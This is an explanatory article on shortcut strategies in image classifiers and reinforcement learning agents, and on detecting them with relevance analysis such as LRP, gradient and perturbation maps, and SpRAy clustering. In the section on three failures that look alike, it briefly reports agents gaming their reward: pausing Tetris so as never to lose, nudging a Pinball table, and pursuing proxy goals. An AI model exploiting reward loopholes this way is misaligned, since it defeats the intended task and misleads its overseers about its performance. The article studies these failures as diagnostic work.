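# Detecting and correcting shortcut strategies in reinforcement learning agents through relevance analysis

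## What is a shortcut strategy, and why can a high score hide one?

A shortcut strategy gets right answers in training by relying on a cue that may not accompany the right answer elsewhere. Shortcuts occur in image classifiers, language models and reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Relevance analysis, a family of methods that divide responsibility for a model's decision among the parts of its input, is one way to look for them. Psychologists knew about the phenomenon long before computer scientists did, and many people in machine learning still call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse of that name.

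Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who showed him to crowds in Germany in the early 1900s. Von Osten asked questions about addition, spelling and the calendar, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof, usually correctly. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse under different conditions. When Hans read numbers from cards, he tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials in which nobody present did. With large blinders on, he answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which the questioner made without noticing as the taps reached the right number.

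Pfungst thought it possible that nobody had taught Hans this on purpose. Von Osten rewarded right answers with carrots. The wooden pins, counting balls and spoken words changed from lesson to lesson, while the movement of the teacher's body was the "one constant element". As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and the jerk shrank, which made the cue harder for people to see. The cue was also hard to remove. When Hans wore smaller blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether the horse had peeked, and Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that Hans needed no visual cue.

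### Spurious cues and core features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), gives a more exact definition. For a given task, the core features are the input features that are relevant to solving it in the intended way. Any correlation between another feature and the answer is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. The feature it relies on is a spurious cue. A cue is spurious however strong the correlation is, even if it accompanied the right answer in every training example.

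The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can do well by using the background. That correlation exists in nature, but others come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer's signature happens to appear only on the pictures of waterbirds. The classifier's purpose determines which feature counts as core. If its users wanted to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the plumage would be the spurious cue.

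### What an agent learns from

An image classifier learns from pictures labelled with the right answer, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards. At each step, the agent observes a state, a description of its situation (in a video game, typically the pixels on the screen), and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as learning a policy that comes close to maximising long-term reward, without direct access to an accurate description of the environment.

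Many methods do this by estimating action values, also called Q-values. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines the action value as the expected discounted reward of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Q-learning, a classic algorithm, the agent's final policy is to take the action with the highest value. Explaining why such an agent moved left therefore means finding which parts of the screen contributed to the value of moving left.

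In online reinforcement learning, as Chen and colleagues point out, training data come only from the agent's own interactions with the environment, so a change in the policy changes what the agent sees next. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect in a small simulated forest where the agent earns reward by chopping trees, and where trees grow back faster the more of them are left. At first the agent chops too badly to thin the forest, and each improvement earns it more reward. Once it is good enough to thin the forest, it goes on to cut down the last few trees, and in most runs it then earns almost no reward for a long time before it learns restraint. The agent's improvement led it into situations that its earlier experience had not covered, even though nobody had altered the environment. The same dependence can presumably let an agent keep relying on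 a spurious cue, since an agent that plays well may seldom visit the states in which the cue would fail.

### Three failures that look alike

There are at least three reasons why an agent can do well in training and still behave in a way nobody wanted, and people often use the word "shortcut" for all of them.

A model with a high score may rely on a spurious cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found an image classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. The classifier was using the wrong part of the image, which becomes apparent once the tag is removed.

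An agent may exploit a loophole, which is a flaw in the environment or the reward. Geirhos and colleagues cite an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris so as never to lose, instead of learning to play. Another example is an Atari Pinball agent that scores by nudging the table. Such an agent has not misread its inputs. It receives real reward and keeps exploiting the flaw until someone fixes the game.

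An agent may also pursue a proxy goal, one that coincided with the intended goal in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Similarly, the CoinRun agent runs past a coin to the end of the level. The reward function in these experiments was correct, which gives a practical way to tell a proxy goal from a loophole. After the change, an agent with a proxy goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on, while an agent with a loophole scores highly.

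Pursuing a proxy goal also differs from simply breaking down, because the agent remains competent. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its own past reward. Their definition requires only that the behaviour fit some other goal, not that the agent represent that goal internally.

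Proxy goals and spurious cues overlap, since the maze agent that heads for the corner is both pursuing a proxy and relying on position. But an agent can also pursue a proxy goal without relying on a spurious cue. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent earned reward only for opening chests and needed a key for each. After training where keys were scarce, it went out of its way when they were plentiful to collect them all before opening the last chest. Keys are a core feature of that task, so an analysis of which objects the agent responds to might not reveal the problem.

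### Why the score does not help

Developers usually test a model on examples held back at random from the training data, or test an agent on new episodes of the game it trained on. Either way, the test inputs come from the training distribution. If two decision rules disagree on only one in a thousand inputs from that distribution, their expected accuracies on the test differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point, however differently they behave on inputs from outside it.

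In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: going by shape, going by location, or counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers broke the link between location and category, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to go by location.

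Shah and colleagues found the same thing in a game where an agent gains a point for each apple, loses a point whenever a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are nearly always present and shields are worth having. The agent behaved well over 25 steps, so only a test longer than the training episodes could reveal the problem. Over 200 steps, it often destroyed every monster but still kept gathering shields at the expense of apples.

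### Why more training data may not settle the matter

Examining the training data more closely also does not help when two features always occur together in it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow objects, and nothing in training indicated which they wanted.

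Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a short proof that no method can avoid this problem. The proof uses two features that each predict a yes-or-no label, and two possible worlds that generate identical training data. In one world the first feature is core and the second is spurious, and in the other the roles are reversed. When the features disagree on an input, the right answer in one world is wrong in the other. A classifier trained on the shared data gives the same answer in both worlds, so it is right in exactly one of them. Its accuracies in the two worlds over all such inputs add up to 1, so no classifier can beat one half in both.

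Training data can fail to reveal which of two features determines the label, even when it includes examples where the features disagree. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with coloured images of the digits 0 and 1, in which the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time and its colour 85% of the time. Shape might determine the label, with some noise, while colour follows the label 90% of the time in one half of the data and 80% in the other. Or colour might determine the label, while shape follows it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. With the halves pooled, the two accounts give exactly the same frequencies: both features match the label in 63.75% of cases, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%.

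Models trained on each version were then tested on data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training scored 14.5% when shape was the core feature and 80.1% when colour was. A method that tries to guess the hidden halves from the data had the opposite result, scoring 67.2% and 17.8%. Only a method that received the true division into halves did reasonably well on both (66.4% and 84.7%). When shape was the core feature, ordinary training had scored 86.4% on the training data, but a model that used shape alone could have reached only about 75%, so the high score depended on the shortcut.

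Agents often learn a shortcut even when their experience contains the information needed to distinguish it from the intended goal. The shield-gathering agent, for example, ate some apples and never received reward for a shield. Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner of the maze. The agent improved as they enlarged the region, but it kept using location until the region was quite large. This is partly because a shortcut may be easier to learn or less noisy than the core feature, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes. The outcome also depends on chance, including the random numbers that initialise the network.

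Somebody therefore has to supply outside knowledge. This can be a label that records which group or environment each example came from, as in the digit experiment, or a mask over pixels that should not matter. It can also be an intervention that alters only one feature, or a changed environment, such as a maze with the cheese somewhere else. The network's design can supply some of this knowledge too. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, would not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons. Better ways of choosing training environments also help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents were less prone to proxy goals when training favoured high-regret levels, where the agent fell far short of what was achievable, than when it varied the levels at random. Even so, somebody has to define a range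 of levels in which the goal and the proxy call for different behaviour.

Relevance analysis can indicate that a decision drew on the corner of a photograph, but a person has to judge whether the corner should count. Researchers first look for a suspect cue, often with relevance maps, which score each part of the input by its contribution to the output. They then change or remove the cue and measure whether behaviour changes, as Pfungst did with the blinders. If it does, they retrain the model to depend less on that cue, then test again for that cue and others. Alavi's procedure automates a similar loop for image classifiers and stops when no candidate edit to the image shifts the model's output significantly more than edits known to be irrelevant.

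## How does relevance analysis trace a decision back to the input?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a number a network has computed, such as the value of moving left, and divides it among the pixels or other inputs that produced it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. LRP works on a network that has already been trained, and nobody has to label which parts of an image matter.

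A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In a forward pass, each neuron multiplies the output of each neuron below it by a learned weight and adds up the products. It usually adds a constant, called a bias, and then applies a simple function to the sum. In Atari agents this function is typically ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

LRP goes through the same connections in reverse. The relevance of the output neuron is the output itself. That neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its sum. Each of those neurons adds up the shares it receives and divides the total in the same way, until the shares reach the input. In symbols, the relevance of neuron i is

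Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here j runs over the neurons in the layer above, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j (in the simplest case, the output of i times the connecting weight). The index k runs over all the neurons that feed into j.

The fractions of relevance that a neuron passes down add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance, and the input scores add up to the original output. This is LRP's conservation property. If the output is 3 and one patch of the screen has a relevance of 0.6, that patch accounts for a fifth of the output. Biases contribute to the output but belong to no input, so Samek, Arras and colleagues write conservation as an approximate equality in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Some versions of LRP ignore the biases when calculating the shares, which in effect spreads their contribution over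 the inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose that an agent playing Pong receives only two numbers: the ball's offset from the agent's paddle, which is currently 1, and the opponent's offset, which is 2. The ball is a core feature. The opponent's position would be a spurious cue if, say, the opponent always followed the ball in training. Two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(1·1 + 0.5·2) = 2

h₂ = ReLU(0·1 + 1·2) = 2

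and the value of moving up is

Q = 1·h₁ + 0.5·h₂ = 3

The output's relevance is 3. The first hidden neuron contributed 2 of this and the second contributed 1, so they receive relevances of 2 and 1. Half of the first neuron's sum came from the ball and half from the opponent, so it passes 1 to each. The second neuron's sum came entirely from the opponent, so it passes its 1 to the opponent. The ball therefore has a relevance of 1 and the opponent has 2.

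The gradient gives a different result. It measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the other stays fixed. Raising the ball's offset by 0.1 adds 0.1 to h₁ and nothing to h₂, so Q rises by 0.1. Raising the opponent's offset by 0.1 adds 0.05 to h₁ and 0.1 to h₂, so Q rises by 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The gradient is therefore 1 for both inputs.

Both answers are correct, because the agent's estimate is equally sensitive to the two inputs, but the opponent's offset contributes twice as much to it in this state. If the opponent's offset were 0.1 instead of 2, its relevance would fall to 0.1 and both gradients would stay at 1. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) argues that a local feature should count as relevant only if the classifier reacts to it and the feature is present. A gradient reflects only the first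 condition. For example, if a linear classifier responds to a watermark, the gradient at the watermark's position is the same for every picture, including those without one.

Contribution also has a weakness, because it depends on where the scale starts. If the designers measured the opponent's offset from a point 2 units further along, the offset for the same position would be 0. If they also adjusted the biases to compensate, the agent would play exactly as before, but the opponent would receive no relevance.

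### Why there are several rules

Many ways of dividing the output satisfy conservation, and some are misleading. Bach and colleagues give the example of dividing a linear classifier's output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The scores add up to the output, but they all share its sign, so evidence against the prediction looks like evidence for it. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy.

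The basic rule fails when the contributions to a neuron add up to exactly zero, because the formula then divides by zero. If they nearly cancel, the neuron passes down positive and negative shares much larger than its own relevance. In a ReLU network without biases, applying the basic rule in every layer is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, as in the Pong example, and Samek and colleagues warn that methods relying on the gradients of deep networks tend to produce noisy maps.

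The table shows how four versions of the rule treat a neuron with a relevance of 1 that receives contributions of +10 and −9.

| Rule | How it divides relevance | Share of +10 | Share of −9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | In proportion to each contribution | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | As above, but with ε added to the size of the sum in the denominator | 5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | Among positive contributions only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
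| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Twice the relevance to positive contributions, minus once to negative ones | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The ε-rule dampens the extreme shares, but here it loses half of the relevance. The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, also called the z⁺-rule, preserves the total relevance but leaves out all evidence against the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it for their Atari agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) also uses it for agents that play from pixels, but switches to α = 2 and β = 1 for a simulated human arm, whose inputs can be negative.

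Under all four versions, a black pixel receives no relevance because its value of zero contributes nothing. Lapuschkin and colleagues wanted relevance to reach the whole screen, including the black background, so they used the w²-rule in the lowest layer. This rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores pixel values.

This choice can change the conclusion even though the agent stays the same. If the lowest layer of the Pong example uses the w²-rule, the first hidden neuron's relevance of 2 is divided in the ratio 1 to 0.25. The ball ends up with 1.6 and the opponent with 1.4, so the ball now appears to matter more.

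Researchers often combine rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε-rule in the fully connected layers, where every neuron takes input from the whole layer below, and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. Because LRP uses the network's internal structure, someone has to design the backward pass for each kind of layer.

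### Gradient, integrated-gradient and perturbation maps

A gradient map scores each pixel by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, often squared or as an absolute value. It takes one backward pass and requires no choice of rule, but its scores do not add up to the output and describe only the effect of very small changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared gradient maps with LRP maps on agents playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The LRP maps highlighted the ball, whereas the gradient maps were strongest around it, where the ball would have had to be to change the predicted value most. The LRP maps also highlighted the tunnels that the agents dug through the wall, where the gradient maps showed nothing. A tunnel consists of black pixels, which could receive relevance only because of the w²-rule. The LRP result therefore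 suggests that filters covering the tunnel contributed to the decision, but it does not show that the tunnel's own pixels added anything to the output.

Integrated gradients replace the single derivative with an average. The user chooses a baseline input b, such as a black screen, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x. Each input's score is its total change times its average gradient along the way:

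score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for x and for b. In the Pong example, a baseline with both offsets at 0 gives 1 for the ball and 2 for the opponent, the same scores as LRP with the basic rule. A baseline with the ball at 0 and the opponent already at 2 gives 1 for the ball and 0 for the opponent, because the opponent's position matches the baseline. For the same reason, black pixels always score 0 against a black baseline. Averaging the gradient over many points also takes more computation than calculating it once.

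To make a perturbation map, the researcher changes part of the input and records how much the output changes, which requires no access to the inside of the network. The simplest version slides a black or grey patch across the screen. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) instead blurred a small circle around each of many points, which leaves the agent with less information about what is there. In the Pong example, setting the ball's offset to 0 lowers the value by 1 and setting the opponent's to 0 lowers it by 2, which again matches LRP. The match fails when inputs matter only in combination. If the output is x times y, setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, so each input is credited with the whole output and the two scores add up to twice the output.

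Perturbation maps are also slow, because each change needs a new forward pass. Huber (2024) reports in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that covering an Atari screen one pixel at a time took 10.9 seconds per map, compared with 2.8 seconds for patches two pixels wide and 1.3 seconds for patches three pixels wide. LRP takes about as long as a single backward pass, a difference that matters when mapping thousands of frames.

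### Which of an agent's outputs to explain

For a classifier, the natural output to explain is the score of the class it chose. An agent that estimates action values has one output for each action, and researchers usually start from the highest. That value depends on both how good the situation is and how good the action is. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) say in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that evaluations of saliency maps should account for this ambiguity. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a trained Breakout agent gave nearly equal values to all its actions on most frames. The values diverged mainly when a falling ball reached the height at which the agent had to act. On most frames, then, a map of the highest action value probably explains why the agent expects a good score more than why it chose that action.

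In the Pong example, suppose the value of moving down is 0.5·h₂, which is 1. Moving up is better by 3 − 1 = 2. This difference is h₁, so LRP divides it equally between the ball and the opponent. The rest of the opponent's relevance came through h₂, which raises both action values by the same amount and so does not affect the choice. Someone who explained only the value of moving up would overestimate the opponent's role in the decision.

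An action's advantage is how much better it is than the alternatives. Huber estimates it as the action value minus the average over all actions, which here is 3 − 2 = 1. The ball and the opponent each contribute 0.5. Relevance maps of both the action value and the advantage seem useful for finding shortcuts, because a cue that affects only the action value distorts what the agent expects but can change what the agent does if it affects the advantage.

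Some agents use a dueling network, in which one branch estimates the value of the state and another estimates the advantage of each action. The network subtracts the average advantage and adds the two results to get the action value. Explaining each branch separately gives maps that do not add up to the action value. Huber, Schiller and André (2019) instead start from the action value and divide it between the branches in proportion to their positive parts, as described in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. If the state contributes 2 and the advantage 1, the branches receive 2 and 1. If the state contributes 5 and the advantage −2, the state branch receives all 3. If both contributions are negative, neither branch receives anything, because neither supports the action.

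Other agents produce a policy directly. They compute a score for each action, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to the way people walk, starts the backward pass from the scores before softmax. Doing the same with a policy has a similar problem to the one with action values. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so an input that raises all of them equally receives relevance without affecting the policy.

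The same choice arises with perturbation methods. Greydanus and colleagues compare all of the agent's outputs before and after the blur and take half the squared distance between them, so a region can score highly without affecting the chosen action. Huber describes a later method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), designed to avoid this. It gives a high score only if the change makes the chosen action less likely and leaves the relative likelihoods of the other actions mostly unchanged.

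Comparing agents of different kinds is harder still, because they may have no output in common. Beylier and colleagues studied four training algorithms, two that produce a policy and two that estimate future reward. They compared the agents at the last hidden layer, which all four have. They first passed relevance from the output down to that layer and kept the smallest set of neurons that held at least 90% of it. They then made a map for each of these neurons and added up the maps, weighted by each neuron's relevance. In the agents that produce a policy, the same layer also feeds an estimate of the state's value, and both outputs shape the layer during training. The maps for these agents may therefore mix features that guide action with features that only help to predict reward.

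LRP explains how far an output is from zero, so when actions are continuous, an output of zero needs a meaning. The simulated arm's outputs are changes in muscle activation between −1 and 1. Zero means no change in activation, so the relevance explains why the agent tensed or relaxed a muscle.

### From stacked frames and pixels to objects

A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so Atari agents usually receive the last four frames as a stack of 4 × 84 × 84 numbers. LRP gives each number a relevance score. Lapuschkin and colleagues add the four scores at each position to get a single map, then divide the map by its largest absolute value so that every score lies between −1 and 1. The addition preserves the total relevance but hides whether it lay on the newest frame or an older one, which might have indicated whether the agent was using the ball's movement or only its position.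 The division makes a map easier to view, but two maps can then look equally bright even if one explains an action value ten times as large.

Conservation makes it simple to go from pixels to objects, since an object's relevance is the sum over its pixels. Positive and negative scores on the same object can cancel out, though the z⁺-rule avoids this by producing no negative scores. Size is a bigger difficulty, as a wall of bricks may collect more relevance than a ball just by covering more of the screen. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore calculate

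relative relevance = (relevance on object / total relevance) × (area of frame / area of object)

so that an object with exactly its proportionate share scores 1. Suppose that on an 84 × 84 screen, 1,000 pixels of brick hold 30% of the relevance and 36 pixels of ball hold 5%. The bricks score 2.1 and the ball scores 9.8. The bricks account for more of the output, but the ball has far more relevance per pixel. The raw share seems the better guide to how much a decision rests on a cue, while the corrected figure makes small cues harder to miss.

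Beylier and colleagues compare the same objects across agents on a fixed set of 50 inputs instead of correcting for area, so differences in size affect every agent alike. Every object must be present in each input, and in images the objects must not overlap. The method also requires a list of objects in advance, so it will not single out a cue missing from that list. Distances and speeds are difficult as well. For example, an agent may rely on the gap between ball and paddle, but that gap has no pixels of its own to which relevance can be assigned.

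### Selective LRP

A map of a whole game screen often highlights many things at once, but people tend to prefer explanations that pick out specific evidence to ones that list every possible cause. Partly for this reason, Huber and colleagues also proposed a more selective version of LRP in their 2019 paper. They designed it for agents with three convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. In the fully connected layers, the method distributes relevance using the z⁺-rule. In the convolutional layers, each neuron passes all its relevance to the input that contributed most. The last step, from the first convolutional layer to the pixels, uses the z⁺-rule again, because following only the largest contribution would highlight just a few pixels.

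The selective rule preserves the total relevance and produces no negative scores, but it discards every contribution to a convolutional neuron except the largest. If a neuron with a relevance of 10 received contributions of 5, 4 and 1, the z⁺-rule would pass down 5, 4 and 1, whereas the selective rule would pass all 10 to the input that contributed 5. This is a disadvantage when searching for shortcuts, because a spurious cue that regularly contributes slightly less than a core feature could be missing from the map. The risk is probably greatest when the two are close together on the screen, because each convolutional neuron covers only part of the screen.

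Huber and colleagues compared the two rules on example screens from three Atari games. In Enduro, a driving game, the z⁺-rule highlighted the cars and the edge of the road, and the selective rule highlighted only the cars ahead of the player. In Space Invaders, the z⁺-rule highlighted most of the aliens and all the obstacles that the player can hide behind, and the selective rule highlighted only aliens on the edge of the formation. The researchers concluded that the agent was not paying attention to the obstacles, and suggested that the best strategy may not need them. That conclusion seems too strong, because the z⁺-rule had assigned relevance to the obstacles and the selective rule may have discarded it. Removing the obstacles from the game and watching the agent play would be a better test.

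A simpler way to get a sparse map is to show only the highest scores from the z⁺-rule. Huber and colleagues tried this with the top 42 scores. In Space Invaders the result resembled the selective map, but in Ms. Pac-Man it no longer showed the player's position. A threshold that suits one game may therefore not suit another. Cutting off the lower scores also breaks conservation.

Huber later tested the selective maps by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. The maps depended on what the network had learned, but too little on the fully connected layers, which turn visual features into values for particular actions. As a result, the maps do not distinguish well between actions, and they are better evidence of what the convolutional layers responded to than of why the agent chose one move over another.

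## What shortcuts has relevance analysis found in classifiers and agents?

Relevance analysis has found clear shortcuts in image classifiers but few in reinforcement learning agents. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported five spurious cues in two image classifiers: a source tag, hurdles, water, clear sky and the padding at the edge of an image. Researchers have also studied agents that play Pinball, Breakout, Pong, CoinRun and Ms. Pac-Man. Of these, only the agents that learned CoinRun from very few levels appear to have relied on a spurious cue, and the evidence for that is indirect.

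### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the edges and textures in an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two did about equally well on horses, with average precisions of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks images with horses above those without.) Across all 20 classes, the network averaged 72.1% and the Fisher vector classifier 60.0%, so horses looked like one of the older method's strengths.

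In the LRP maps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated on a source tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse images in PASCAL VOC carried such a tag, and these images all came from the same online collection of horse pictures. Researchers had used the dataset for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited individual images. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from car to horse. Across the whole test set, the Fisher vector classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in images with the tag than in images without it, while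 the tag made little difference to the network.

A cue in a fifth of the images cannot alone explain a score of 80%. Many of the other horse pictures came from riding tournaments, and in those the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. Both classifiers found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, so comparing test images with and without hurdles would have wrongly suggested that the network used them too. The network's relevance, however, lay on the horses and the riders' knees. Horses photographed head-on in mid-jump have a tall, narrow outline, which seems to have made them easy for the network to recognise. The relevance maps showed whether the network was using the hurdles or the horses and riders, which the scores could not, although painting out the hurdles would have been a more direct test.

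The same classifier recognised boats by the water at the bottom of the picture. A boat below the horizon counted as evidence against "boat", because it hid some of the water. The classifier labelled a picture of a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". It recognised aeroplanes partly by clear sky in the top corners, and anything that interrupted the sky received negative relevance.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network avoided these shortcuts. The Fisher vector method summarises different areas of the image separately, so the classifier can attach weight specifically to the bottom left corner. The network had already learned to recognise zebras and sorrel horses from ImageNet, so it only needed to adapt existing features. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them separately.

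### Sorting the maps with SpRAy

Finding the tag required people to look at maps one at a time, which is impractical for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person need only inspect a few examples from each group. It has four steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. The study used 20 × 20 grids, and grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
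3. Link each map to the maps most like it, and apply spectral clustering to the resulting network of links.
4. Look for a gap in the eigenvalues that spectral clustering produces, which indicates how many distinct groups there are, and inspect the groups.

The eigenvalues are those of the matrix L = D − W. W contains the strength of the link between each pair of maps, and D is a diagonal matrix containing each map's total link strength. If the maps fall into groups with no links between them, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups.

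Suppose there are four maps, A, B, C and D, with a link of strength 1 between A and B and another between C and D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros show that there are two groups. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between B and C changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.095 to 2, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. Real maps rarely fall into completely separate groups, so in practice people look for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues also rescaled L so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images.

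For the Fisher vector classifier's horse images, the eigengaps suggested four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other tournament scenery, tags in portrait images, and tags in landscape images. Neither the network's relevance maps nor the photographs had a comparable structure. Clustering the photographs would therefore probably have missed the tag, which covers only a few pixels.

The tag probably forms two groups because it appears in different places when portrait and landscape images are resized to the same square. SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it groups decisions by where the relevance is, not by which object is there. This works for a tag that stays in one corner, but it might scatter a cue that moves, like the opponent's paddle in Pong, across many groups. SpRAy can also assign individual images to the wrong group.

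### The aeroplane classifier and the padding

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the network, which had seemed sound when Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected its maps for all 20 classes by hand. The eigenvalues for the aeroplane class rose unusually fast, with several large gaps, and in one small group of maps the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image.

The developers had added those edges to the original photographs because the network accepts only square images. They filled the missing space by copying the pixels at the border, which usually produced plain blue strips when the photograph showed an aeroplane in flight.

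Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the strips mattered by making the images square in other ways. They filled the space with mirrored image content, sky blue, a random colour or random noise, or cropped the image instead. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score of the aeroplane images. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did. In pictures of other objects, adding plain borders raised the aeroplane score. The effect was stronger in about 3,800 landscape images, which needed padding at the top and bottom, than in about 900 portrait images, which needed it at the sides. This matches the maps, in which the top and bottom edges mattered most.

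The padding influenced the network consistently but did not dominate its decisions. With noise at the edges, the part of the map covering the photograph hardly changed, so the network was still responding to the aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also compared the average relevance per pixel outside and inside the box around each object. This ratio was low for aeroplanes, which correctly suggested that the network relied mainly on the planes but did not reveal the influence of the padding. Averaging over a whole class can hide a shortcut that affects part of it.

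### Scaling SpRAy to ImageNet

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes, but the standard ImageNet benchmark has 1,000. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy to rank the classes automatically by how likely they are to contain something unusual.

Spectral clustering gives every map a set of coordinates that places similar maps close together. Anders and colleagues divide these points into clusters in several ways and measure how cleanly the clusters separate each time. They use Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the scatter between the cluster averages with the scatter inside the clusters. The score for a class is the average over all the clusterings:

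τ = (1 / number of clusterings) · Σ separability of each clustering

For example, suppose one cluster has points at 0 and 2 on a line and another has points at 10 and 12. The cluster averages are 1 and 11, and the overall average is 6. The scatter between clusters is 5² + 5² = 50, and the scatter inside them is 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 4, so the ratio is 12.5. If the second cluster's points were at 3 and 5, the ratio would fall to about 1.1. The method also normalises the scores. People can then start with the classes that have the highest τ and plot the coordinates in two dimensions to see the groups. Anders and colleagues applied their methods to ImageNet, the Adience collection of faces and ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion images.

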